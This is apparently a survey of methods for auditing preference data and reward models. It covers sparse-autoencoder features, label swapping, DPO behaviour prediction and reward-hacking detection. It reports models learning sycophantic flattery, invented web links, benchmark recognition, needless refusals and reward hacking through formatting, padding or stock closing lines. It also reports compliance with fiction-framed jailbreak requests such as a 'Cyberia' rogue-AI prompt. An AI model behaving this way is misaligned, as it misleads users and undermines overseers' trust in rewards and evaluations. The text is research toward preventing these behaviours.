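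Some of these preferences conflict. LMArena's voters disfavor refusals, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF disfavor compliance with harmful requests. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues used a language model to check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 properties. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it on LMArena but was the most disliked of the properties on PRISM.

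Developers often merge such datasets before training. Standard reward models give each response a single score regardless of who is judging, so opposing preferences may partly cancel out, or the model may follow whichever dataset has more relevant pairs. An auditor can use WIMHF to find such conflicts before training, but the method doesn't predict how they will resolve.

### Why annotators chose as they did

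In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that stress sustainability lose about two comparisons in three. The annotators may have disliked them for answering a question the user hadn't asked. For example, one rejected response recommends renting or buying second-hand when a user wants elegant outfits for a formal event, and another opens with the environmental impact of being online when a beginner asks how to build a website. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are indifferent to the environment, partly because 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

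This explanation is plausible, but WIMHF can't confirm it, because its features come from the responses alone and whether a remark is off topic depends on the prompt. A single feature therefore covers both relevant and irrelevant mentions of sustainability. Politics may also play a part, because the strength of the dislike varied significantly with annotators' political leanings. It also varied between individuals, and if their weights follow the bell curve the analysis assumes, about one annotator in ten leans toward responses that mention sustainability.

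A simplified example shows why the labels can't settle the question. Suppose that every response that mentions sustainability also misses the user's question, and that such responses win 33% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about −0.7. Three different sets of motives fit these labels equally well:

| What annotators care about | Weight on sustainability | Weight on missing the question | Predicted win rate if sustainability is relevant |
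|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike sustainability | −0.7 | 0 | 33% |
| They dislike irrelevance | 0 | −0.7 | 50% |
| They like sustainability but dislike irrelevance more | +0.3 | −1.0 | 57% |

The labels determine only the sum of the two weights, and more pairs of the same kind would not separate them. A simple linear reward model, trained with the usual penalty on large weights, would split the −0.7 equally. A response that mentions sustainability would then have a 41% chance of winning even when the user had asked about the environment. This could happen even if every annotator cared only about relevance.

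In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe this as a general problem with inferring preferences from choices. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes and a focus on the liberal arts, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for names that come early in the alphabet. People rule out the alphabetical explanation because they know what students tend to care about, but a standard preference model treats every difference between the options as a possible reason.

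They tried to supply some of this background knowledge by having a language model propose reasons for choosing between options and condense them into ten named dimensions. The preference model could use only those dimensions. This raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using ten random directions. However, ten unnamed principal components, which involve no guesses about reasons, did about as well on films and only somewhat worse on dilemmas. Much of the gain may therefore come from using directions along which the options vary a lot.

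Their experiment also gives reason to doubt that people's approval shows whether a model has found their motives. In one version, participants could confirm or remove the reasons the model had inferred from their film choices. These corrections did not improve the model's predictions, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste. An annotator or outside researcher may likewise endorse a WIMHF description because it sounds right.

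Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which a correlation in preference data reveals a cause. One is that the relevant properties must occur in every combination, which rules out the sustainability example above. Strong but imperfect correlation also causes errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on UltraFeedback pairs, with labels computed from a known formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8% on new pairs of the same kind but 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63. Models trained on uncorrelated qualities also lost about five points on the negatively correlated pairs, so correlation in the training data explains only part of the drop.

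Another condition is that people who judge one kind of response do not differ systematically from those who judge another. LMArena does not meet this condition, because its users vote on answers to their own prompts. The people who see a refusal of a sexual or violent request are mostly those who made such a request. Their votes reflect what they wanted at that moment, and the general public, or even other LMArena users, might judge the same pair of responses differently.

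The analysis must also account for every property that affects the choice. WIMHF's main regressions control only for length. The researchers also fit the ten strongest features of each dataset together. All ten remained significant on Community Alignment, so the sustainability result probably doesn't just reflect one of the other nine, such as a dislike of cultural and spiritual reflections. But relevance to the prompt is not among the features, so no regression on them can control for it.

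Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, warn that discovering properties of texts and estimating their effects from the same data can lead to overfitting. WIMHF is less exposed to this risk than many methods because its autoencoder is trained without the labels.

Researchers could separate the motives by having annotators judge pairs of responses that differ only in whether they mention sustainability, for prompts where it is relevant and prompts where it isn't. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains that comparing texts with and without a property isolates its effect only if everything else a reader perceives stays the same, which is hard to arrange. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use sparse features to suggest which properties to test, then strengthen a feature inside a language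 model as it writes. They note that this usually changes related properties too.

A good embedding of a text encodes the property under study, so controlling for the whole embedding leaves no comparable texts with and without that property. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the part of the embedding that predicts the property and control for the rest. In simulations, this brought their estimates much closer to the true effects, but they have not yet shown that it works with real readers.

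A developer who only wants to anticipate what a model might learn does not need to know the annotators' motives. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not it influenced the annotators. The motives do matter when choosing a remedy. If annotators rejected the sustainability responses as irrelevant, their labels are correct and swapping them would make the data worse. Adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant would be a better fix.

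### Errors, tastes and unwanted votes

The clearest case of label swapping involved LMArena's votes against refusals. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the most extreme values of the refusal feature, then retrained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The original safety score was far below chance, so the original model had learned to rank safe answers low, and swapping a fairly small number of pairs undid much of that. The researchers did not test how a chat model trained against the new reward model would behave.

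The same votes affect LMArena's public ranking of models. Recomputing the ranking with 1,000 swapped labels changed the Elo ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Few of the swapped labels were errors by the dataset's own standard. LMArena collects users' preferences, and a user who wanted a story and voted against a refusal reported their preference accurately. A developer may still have good reason not to train on that vote, but that is a decision about how the model should behave. Some of the pairs with the most extreme values involve sexual content that most developers would want a model to refuse. In more debatable pairs, one user asks for a comic script about a cartoon character's indigestion, and another asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. Swapping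 those labels teaches the reward model to prefer refusing these requests too.

The votes may also reflect dislike of how models refuse. In a user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. How the chatbot handled a request accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its behaviour, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. Some LMArena voters might therefore have accepted a more helpful refusal. Dislike of refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for sexual content persisted after Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused.

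Other preferences are matters of taste. Community Alignment's annotators strongly favour lists over prose on average, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them prefer prose. A developer could let users choose, since swapping the labels would only replace the majority's taste with the minority's. When the researchers learned each annotator's weight for this one feature from up to 16 conversations, predictions of that annotator's later choices improved slightly, by 1.1 points of AUC.

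HH-RLHF's dislike of uncertainty is an error by the dataset's own standard when annotators preferred a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know", but not when they preferred a direct answer to an evasive one. WIMHF's feature covers both uncertainty and deflection, so its values can't separate the two cases, and an auditor would have to check the facts in each pair. A reward model could learn to penalise all uncertainty. Movva and colleagues flag this risk and cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF increased overconfidence.

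Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. The chosen response was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, the gap was about 14 points for valid factual claims, which a good answer usually has to agree with.

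Invalid claims about moral or personal matters are a better test of whether annotators reward unwarranted agreement. On these claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters therefore did reward unwarranted agreement, but an average over all claims would have hidden how much the datasets differ. The differences may come from who the annotators were and what they were asked to do, as well as from the responses.

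If users are usually right in the training data, a reward model can fit most of the labels by favouring agreement in general, and it will then favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Swapping labels can't fix this, because the labels are already correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the mix of valid and invalid claims before training and reweighting the data so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated on claims that need correcting.

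## Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

WIMHF can't show which patterns in the labels a particular model will learn. Bhalla and colleagues try to predict this before preference training starts. They run the SFT checkpoint on every pair, use a sparse autoencoder to turn its activations into features, and look for parts of the dataset where the labels favour responses with a given feature. They then train the model with DPO and check whether its responses change as predicted.

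### Why feature differences could predict training

A simplified model of DPO shows why comparing chosen and rejected responses might be enough. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes each response by a list of feature values, φ, and assumes that the policy gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ contains one weight per feature. Let Δφ be the chosen response's feature values minus the rejected one's. If the SFT checkpoint has the same form, with weights θ_ref, the DPO loss for the pair becomes

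−log σ(β(θ − θ_ref)·Δφ).

Training starts at θ = θ_ref, where every pair counts equally, so the first step moves θ in the direction of the average Δφ. A feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones therefore gains weight, even if it did not influence the judges' choices.

Later steps follow this average less closely, because pairs that the model already ranks correctly contribute less to each update. Features also interact, since raising the weight on one makes the policy produce more of any other feature that tends to occur with it. The average difference is a reasonable first guess at how the model's use of a feature will change, but it needs testing because real networks don't have this simple form.

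### Starting from a response concept

Bhalla and colleagues sort their autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features into 814 clusters of features that tend to fire on the same texts. One of these, for example, covers discussion of Judaism and Christianity. A feature counts as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. For each pair and each cluster, they compute

u = (features present in chosen − features present in rejected) / (features in the cluster).

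If a cluster has ten features, of which six are present in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, u is 0.4.

They then sort the pairs into 512 groups whose responses contain similar concepts. To do this, they add up the activity in the two responses and ignore which one was chosen. Two pairs about graphic violence can therefore fall in the same group even if the refusal was chosen in one and rejected in the other, so the grouping doesn't determine which side the labels favour. If they had grouped pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, they would have been sure to find such differences within the groups.

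For each group and each feature cluster, the score is

Δ = (mean of u inside the group) − (mean of u over all the other pairs).

A positive Δ means the labels favour the concept more strongly in this group than elsewhere. Subtracting the dataset-wide mean mainly corrects for length. If chosen responses are longer throughout the dataset, they have room for more features, so almost every cluster will lean toward the chosen side. If this gives a cluster of refusal features a mean of +0.05 across the dataset, a group with a mean of +0.05 gets a Δ of zero, while a group with a mean of −0.15 gets −0.20, which suggests the labels there disfavour refusals.

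The subtraction removes only the part of the length effect that is the same in every group. In a group where the rejected response is usually a one-line refusal and the chosen response a long story, the gap in length is much larger than average, and the excess stays in Δ. Subtracting the outside mean also hides any preference that is equally strong across the whole dataset. If the labels favour bold text equally in every group, Δ is near zero in all of them, although the model will probably learn to use more of it, so an auditor also needs to look at the overall means.

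The 512 groups and 814 clusters form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will have a large Δ by chance. Bhalla and colleagues recompute Δ on two halves of the data and keep a combination only if both results have the same sign. Noise would pass that check half the time, so the ranking matters more. They sort the combinations by the smaller of the two effects, which puts a result that depends on one half of the data far down the list.

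### Starting from a kind of prompt

An auditor may instead want to know what a model will learn to do with a particular kind of request. If refusals are more common among chosen responses than rejected ones, the model might learn to refuse only dangerous requests, or harmless requests for advice as well. To distinguish these possibilities, Bhalla and colleagues also run the autoencoder over the prompts and group the features that tend to fire on the same prompts.

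For each cluster of prompt features, the method selects the preference pairs whose prompts express that cluster most strongly. It then uses the same inside-minus-outside formula to compare the chosen-minus-rejected differences in those pairs with the differences in the rest of the dataset. This produces a hypothesis such as "when the prompt asks about physics, the labels favour praise for the question".

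The response view (starting from a response concept) works better for broad changes in tone, formatting or refusal. The prompt view can find habits that appear only in one narrow context, which an average over the dataset would hide. But its clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs in Dolci. This makes the estimates noisier, and so few pairs may not change the model much.

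### Predicted and observed changes on Dolci

Some of Dolci's preference pairs come from delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, and others come from a pipeline in which a language model judges the responses. About 10,000 of the pairs are multi-turn conversations. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers to get an SFT checkpoint, then trained it with DPO on the preference pairs. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The R² between predicted and observed changes was 0.9 for the response view and 0.58 for the prompt view.

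R² is the share of variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for. If it comes from a fitted line, as is usual for a scatter plot, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76. The clusters that leaned most toward the chosen side in the data generally increased most in the model's responses. This is strong evidence that the average tilt of the labels affects what changes in training, as the simplified model suggests.

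A few large changes can produce a high R². Suppose the predictions are worthless for 95 of 100 clusters, whose changes are all small, and exactly right for the other five, whose changes are 20 times as large. R² would still be about 0.9. An R² of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the method predicts 90% of behaviours, or that a flagged group of pairs has a 90% chance of causing trouble. Because R² is calculated from a fitted line, it also ignores scale, so the predicted changes could all be ten times too big without lowering it.

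The test prompts came from the training data, so the result shows that the model learned what the labels favour on those prompts, but not that the change carries over to new ones. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements. It captures 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci, and both would miss a behaviour that depends on the other 17%. Predictions from simple counts of words and formatting marks would be a useful baseline, since much of what DPO changes is tone and formatting.

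Bhalla and colleagues work for Goodfire, which is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for designing models. In its announcement, Goodfire says the method accurately predicts which behaviours training will amplify, but the R² of 0.9 it cites as support is for features. Goodfire also says it used the method to identify the goblin habit planted in Dolci. In the paper's version of that experiment, the researchers already had a probe for the habit, so they tested whether they could remove a known habit rather than discover an unknown one.

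A replication by people with no stake in the product would therefore be valuable, especially on a different dataset. Dolci is public, and Goodfire has released an explorer for its clusters, so outsiders can at least check the examples. Repeating the prediction test would be harder because the paper describes the autoencoder in two ways. In one passage, it reads layer 24 and is trained partly on web pages from FineWeb. In another, it reads layer 20 and is trained on the Pile, another text collection.

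### Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests

The most serious problem the response view revealed in Dolci was a set of pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. Many of the prompts disguise the request as fiction. One describes a world called Cyberia where real-world ethics don't apply, and asks the assistant to play a rogue AI and find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses.

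The trained models behaved accordingly. When asked about a thriller character who has illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the SFT checkpoint refused, while the DPO model complied but added disclaimers. Llama's average safety score across five benchmarks fell from 0.849 to 0.758. These benchmarks include HarmBench, which tests harmful requests and disguised versions of them, and XSTest, which tests whether a model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows, before and after DPO, how often each model gave harmful responses, how often it answered harmless requests from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, and its average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks.

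| Model | Preference data | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolci | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% | 40.4% → 43.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolci | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% | 54.1% → 62.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Dolci | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Tulu 3 | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% |

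All four models refused both harmless and harmful requests less often. For harmless requests this was an improvement, since the SFT checkpoints had refused about one in ten. The increase in harmful responses ranged from about one percentage point for OLMo 3 7B to 12 for the Tulu model, which trained on different data. The benchmarks are better evidence than the R² that a change carries over to new prompts, because they are separate from the training data. But they don't show how much of the change came from the flagged pairs rather than from a general shift toward answering.

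### Narrow habits found through the prompts

Bhalla and colleagues used the prompt view to identify four narrower habits, and tested each on Llama with 100 prompts. To test for one of them, flattery about physics, they wrote physics questions containing fake equations and had GPT-5.5 rate how much each response praised the question, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 1.32 before DPO to 2.18 after it, a clear increase but still a low level of praise.

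The training pairs suggest an annotator artifact more than a set of label errors. In one pair, a user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The chosen response calls this concern "profoundly valid" and promises a clear definition. The rejected response gives a short definition, then praises its own accuracy and concision. Preferring the chosen response is reasonable, but training on the pair also rewards its flattery.

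Goodfire expected sycophancy to rise in general, but it barely changed on a suite of 15 tests. An average over many tests can hide a rise in one kind of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used a single test, in which the user objects to a correct answer, and found a large increase after DPO on Dolci in OLMo 3 but not in Llama.

Another habit was inventing links. When users ask for resources on sensitive topics, such as stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in healthcare, Dolci's chosen responses tend to list reports and articles with web links, while the rejected ones name organisations without linking to them. After DPO, the number of links that led nowhere rose from 37 to 412. The researchers checked the links automatically, and some websites block such checks, so a few of the 412 may be real. The model also produced more links overall after DPO, so the count doesn't show whether a larger share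 of them were invented.

DPO also made Llama better at recognising benchmarks. Given a description of a benchmark with the name removed, it named the right one 25% of the time, up from 8%. The related preference pairs ask which dataset would suit a research idea. In the examples Bhalla and colleagues print, both responses pick the same dataset, but the chosen one explains why and the rejected one gives only the name. Bhalla and colleagues worry that such knowledge makes evaluations less reliable. However, a model that recognises a benchmark's description may not know its answers or notice when it is being tested. Responses were scored by searching for the right name, so a model that had learned to give longer answers and mention several candidates would score higher without knowing more.

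The strangest behaviour was a tendency to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish with the smell. Prompts for this kind of story make up about 0.3% of Dolci. The chosen responses contain the scene in detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. The model's average score for typical elements of the genre rose from 3.26 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 7. The harm is small, but the example shows that an open-ended search can find behaviours nobody would think to test for.

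People picked these four habits while browsing a long ranked list of hypotheses. All four increased, so the prompt view can find real changes, but this doesn't show how often a highly ranked hypothesis is right. The increases may also have causes outside the flagged pairs. A model that refuses less will write more of the fan fiction regardless of what it learned from those pairs, and removing the fan-fiction or benchmark prompts before retraining did not reduce the behaviour.

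### How much of the signal is style

Bhalla and colleagues found that stylistic formatting, stock refusal phrases and an "assistant-y" tone were prominent across Dolci. Two groups outside Goodfire have used sparse features to study UltraFeedback. Both found that style matters a great deal, though they mean different things by "style".

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, left two Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small adapter that could only turn their sparse features up or down. They trained it with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into style (such as markdown, lists and punctuation), alignment (such as honesty, ethics and safety) and everything else. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the adapter raised style's share of the active features from 19% to about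 50% and cut alignment's from 23% to 13%. The shift was similar in the 9-billion-parameter model.

Switching off the adapter's effect on one category of features at a time showed which changes mattered. In the smaller model, switching off style cancelled 58% of the improvement in the preference loss, while switching off alignment cancelled 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Style therefore mattered more than alignment in both models, but most of the larger model's improvement remained with style switched off.

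The adapter also ruined the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 76% to zero. Ordinary SimPO training kept the GSM8K score at 78%, so it probably reached a low loss in a different way. The experiment is good evidence that a model can lower its loss on UltraFeedback by changing style, but weaker evidence that normal preference training works mainly this way.

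In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) analyzed preference data without any training. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they measured how much more often each feature fires in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and linked these differences to features of the prompt. For Gemma-2-9B, they took the 50 features with the largest differences in each direction and had GPT-5-mini sort them into four kinds, including discourse features, which manage the conversation (for example, by asking for clarification), and structure features, which mark position or layout.

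| Kind of feature | 50 most chosen-leaning | 50 most rejected-leaning | 50 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| Content | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The features associated with rejected responses include filler phrases, polite openings and first-person opinions. Only one of the 100 features directly concerned safety. However, features rank higher if they occur across many prompts, and conversational phrases occur almost everywhere. A comparison with 50 equally common features would show more clearly whether the labels depend more on style than on content.

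Wedgwood and colleagues also tested whether these features affect how responses are rated. They suppressed rejected-leaning features as Gemma-2-9B generated responses, without changing its weights. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4o, rose from 4.39 to 5.02, close to the 5.05 it reached with DPO. Its score on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 21.1 to 20.0. Some of DPO's gain on MT-Bench may therefore come from a better conversational manner. A language-model judge may also give more credit for manner than a person would.

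The two analyses differ on formatting. Structure features are no more common in Wedgwood and colleagues' lists than in the random sample, whereas punctuation and layout were central to Ferrao and colleagues' adapter. Wedgwood and colleagues measured what differs between the responses, while Ferrao and colleagues measured what a model can exploit to lower its loss, which need not be the same. The preference labels also differed, since Ferrao and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback annotated by a reward model. Both studies used a language model to sort the features. Ferrao and colleagues found only moderate to good agreement with human sorting, and Wedgwood and colleagues did not check theirs systematically.

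Differences in style may also come from the models that wrote the responses rather than from annotators' preferences. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on pairs from a fixed pair of models with DPO on pairs from a pool of models and a judge, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. Training differed substantially between the two, which the paper attributes to extra signals that identify the generating models. Nearly half of Dolci comes from a fixed pair of models, so any habit that distinguishes Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B predicts the label there. The praise for physics questions and the lists of links may have entered the dataset this way. A simple test would be to check which models wrote the flagged pairs.

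## Finding exploits inside the reward model

Comparing chosen and rejected responses shows which traits the labels favour, but a trained reward model may weight those traits differently. An auditor can therefore also examine what raises the model's score. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum in their last step, so the auditor can split it into contributions from separate features.

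### Splitting a score into contributions

Let h be the vector of activations just before the output. The final layer, or head, is usually linear and turns h into a score:

r = w·h + b,

where w holds the head's weights and b is a constant. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + e.

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the decoder assigns to it, c is a fixed offset and e is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the features miss. Putting the second line into the first gives

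r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + constant.

Each feature's contribution to the reward is its activation times the reward head's weight along that feature's direction. This decomposition is exact as long as the sum includes the error term w·e.

Suppose a reward model has three features and a constant of zero, and it compares a correct, plain answer (A) with a wrong, heavily formatted one (B).

| Feature | Head's weight | Activation in A | Contribution to A | Activation in B | Contribution to B |
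|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.2 | 1.0 | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Headings and bullet points | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| Hedging | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | | | +0.1 | | −0.1 |
| Score | | | 1.5 | | 1.8 |

The wrong answer wins by 0.3. Without the formatting feature, the correct answer, A, would win by 1.3. The head gives correctness more weight than formatting, so an auditor who read only the weights would miss the problem. Formatting has a larger effect on the result because its activation differs more between the two answers. A policy trained against this model can add headings even when it can't find the correct answer.

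The three features alone put B ahead by 0.5, and the error term reduces that lead to 0.3. If the error had favoured A by more than 0.5, the features would have pointed to the wrong winner. A large contribution from formatting is not in itself an exploit, since readers often prefer a well-organised answer.

### Building the reward from features

One way to remove the error term is to feed the features directly to the head. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, with a design called SARM. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence. They then discard the layers above, attach a linear head to the features, and train the head and the lower layers on preference pairs from the Skywork collection. The score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight, with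 no error term.

The drawback is that the head can't use any information the features leave out. This didn't hurt accuracy in the reported tests, where the largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model of similar origin. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features do carry useful information.

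The sum is exact but long. Under the paper's settings, the largest model has about 65,000 features, 192 of which are active on any response. The weights the paper prints are all similar in size, so most of the difference between features comes from how strongly they activate. Features for calculations and programming have positive weights, and features for insults and criminal advice have negative ones, as a developer would hope.

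Some of the example texts suggest that SARM may reward stock closing lines. GPT-4o named one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of its three printed examples is a stock offer to answer further questions. Another, named for guidance and support, also fires on a friendly sign-off. SARM scores the whole response from its final token, so a closing line may be especially likely to trigger such features. If so, a policy could raise its reward by ending every answer with an offer of more help. The paper doesn't test this, but an auditor could add such an offer to a few hundred responses and score them again.

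Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also constrain the weights. In their model, factor activations and weights cannot be negative, and a prior pushes most of them toward zero, so misleading factors should lose their influence. They tested it on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.123 for their model and 0.488 for a standard reward model.

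However, accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% with the standard model to about 36% with the new one, estimated from its overall score and its results on the easier parts. Guessing would give 50%, so the new model still prefers the worse response on most of these pairs, even though its scores no longer follow length closely. A low correlation with one surface feature therefore doesn't show that the exploit is gone.

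### Recovering a reward from the trained policy

Auditors outside a company often have no access to its reward model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs one from the policy's behaviour. It uses the relation behind DPO, in which a response's reward is the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference checkpoint, up to scaling and a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO leaves the reward as this log-ratio, so it has no reward head to decompose into features.

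IR³ trains a separate network R to learn that ratio. For each prompt, the network scores one response from the trained policy and four from the checkpoint, and training minimises

−log [exp(R(policy's response)) / sum of exp(R) over all five responses].

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when R equals the log ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method needs only sampled text. A sparse autoencoder then splits R into features, and its training adds a penalty on w·e to keep the error term small where it would change the score.

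To find exploits, Beigi and colleagues collect responses that earned a high reward for a bad reason. They average each feature's contribution over these responses and flag the feature if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual contribution.

They tested the first step on five reward models whose true scores they knew. The rank correlation between recovered and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Policies trained on the recovered rewards won between 46% and 49% of comparisons with the original policies, so the two sets of policies were hard to tell apart.

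For a policy that had learned to pad its answers, the method flagged 22 features, covering elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. For an over-cautious policy, it flagged 19, covering refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. The combined contribution of the flagged features identified padded answers with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.79 for a simple heuristic. It identified over-cautious answers with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.71 for the best alternative, the original reward score. Further training that penalised the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

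IR³ needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of padding or over-caution, and these largely determine what it finds, although the paper says it finds these patterns without being told what to look for. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to exploits someone already suspects. The recovered network is also a new model with its own features. It can show what changed between the checkpoint and the policy, as Goodfire's behaviour vectors do, but not how the original reward model computed its scores.

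### Using safety features to remove pairs

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use a reward model's features to choose which training pairs to remove. They first released the work in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's activations. For every feature they computed

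s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ is the feature's total activation over the chosen responses, h⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They treated a feature as safe if s was positive and unsafe if it was negative.

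The method then scores each response by adding up the activations of the safe features, subtracting those of the unsafe features and dividing by the response's length in tokens. The pair's contrast score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A low contrast score means that the chosen response looks less safe than the rejected one.

The contrast score leaves out the head's weights, so it doesn't measure how much each feature contributes to the reward. A small experiment suggests that at least one feature affects the reward. Multiplying its activation by five raised the scores of 20 chosen responses from safety pairs by 1.04 on average, but changed those of 20 ordinary chat responses by only 0.02.

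The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs, about 4,100, and retrained the reward models from scratch. The table gives accuracy on the safety subset of RewardBench.

| Reward model | All pairs | Random 4% removed | Lowest-scoring 4% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 92.30% | 92.97% | 94.20% |
| 3B | 94.86% | 94.32% | 96.46% |

Targeted removal beats random removal by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. The safety part of RewardBench contains 740 pairs, so these gains are about 9 and 16 more correct answers. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly two points. The 4% level was also the best of the five tested, although targeted removal beat random removal at every level in both models.

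The paper's tests of other settings give more reason to doubt the 1B result. The researchers tried eleven variants, each changing one setting, such as the layer, the number of features or the autoencoder's size. With 4% of the pairs removed, the variants averaged 92.9%, the same as random removal, and none reached 94.20%. Some did well at other removal levels, with a top score of 94.46%. The method may well help a little, but an auditor with a new dataset wouldn't know in advance which settings to use. The researchers did not run these variants on the 3B model, so it is unclear whether its larger gain depends on the settings.

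In the other direction, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs lowers the reward model's safety accuracy while leaving its chat accuracy largely intact.

A pair with a low contrast score can still be labelled correctly. In one low-scoring pair, the user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The chosen response starts to explain and the rejected one advises against it, so by a safety standard the label is wrong. In another, the user asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story. The chosen response gives sensible writing advice, and the rejected one refuses to help harm living beings. That label is correct, and removing such pairs could make a reward model favour needless refusals. Nobody has published a blind review of the removed pairs, so we don't know how many were mislabelled.

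### Biases that a probe can and cannot remove

Instead of changing the data, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the trained reward model. They examined five models: three from the second generation of the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older, smaller one based on DeBERTa. For each bias, they built a probe p from final-layer activations, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every activation:

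h → h − (p·h)p.

With a linear head, this edit changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p), subtracting the contribution of a single feature without retraining.

The table averages the paper's results over the five models and, except for length, over four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Bias | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Gap in accuracy between short and long correct answers | 18.5 points | 3.8 points |
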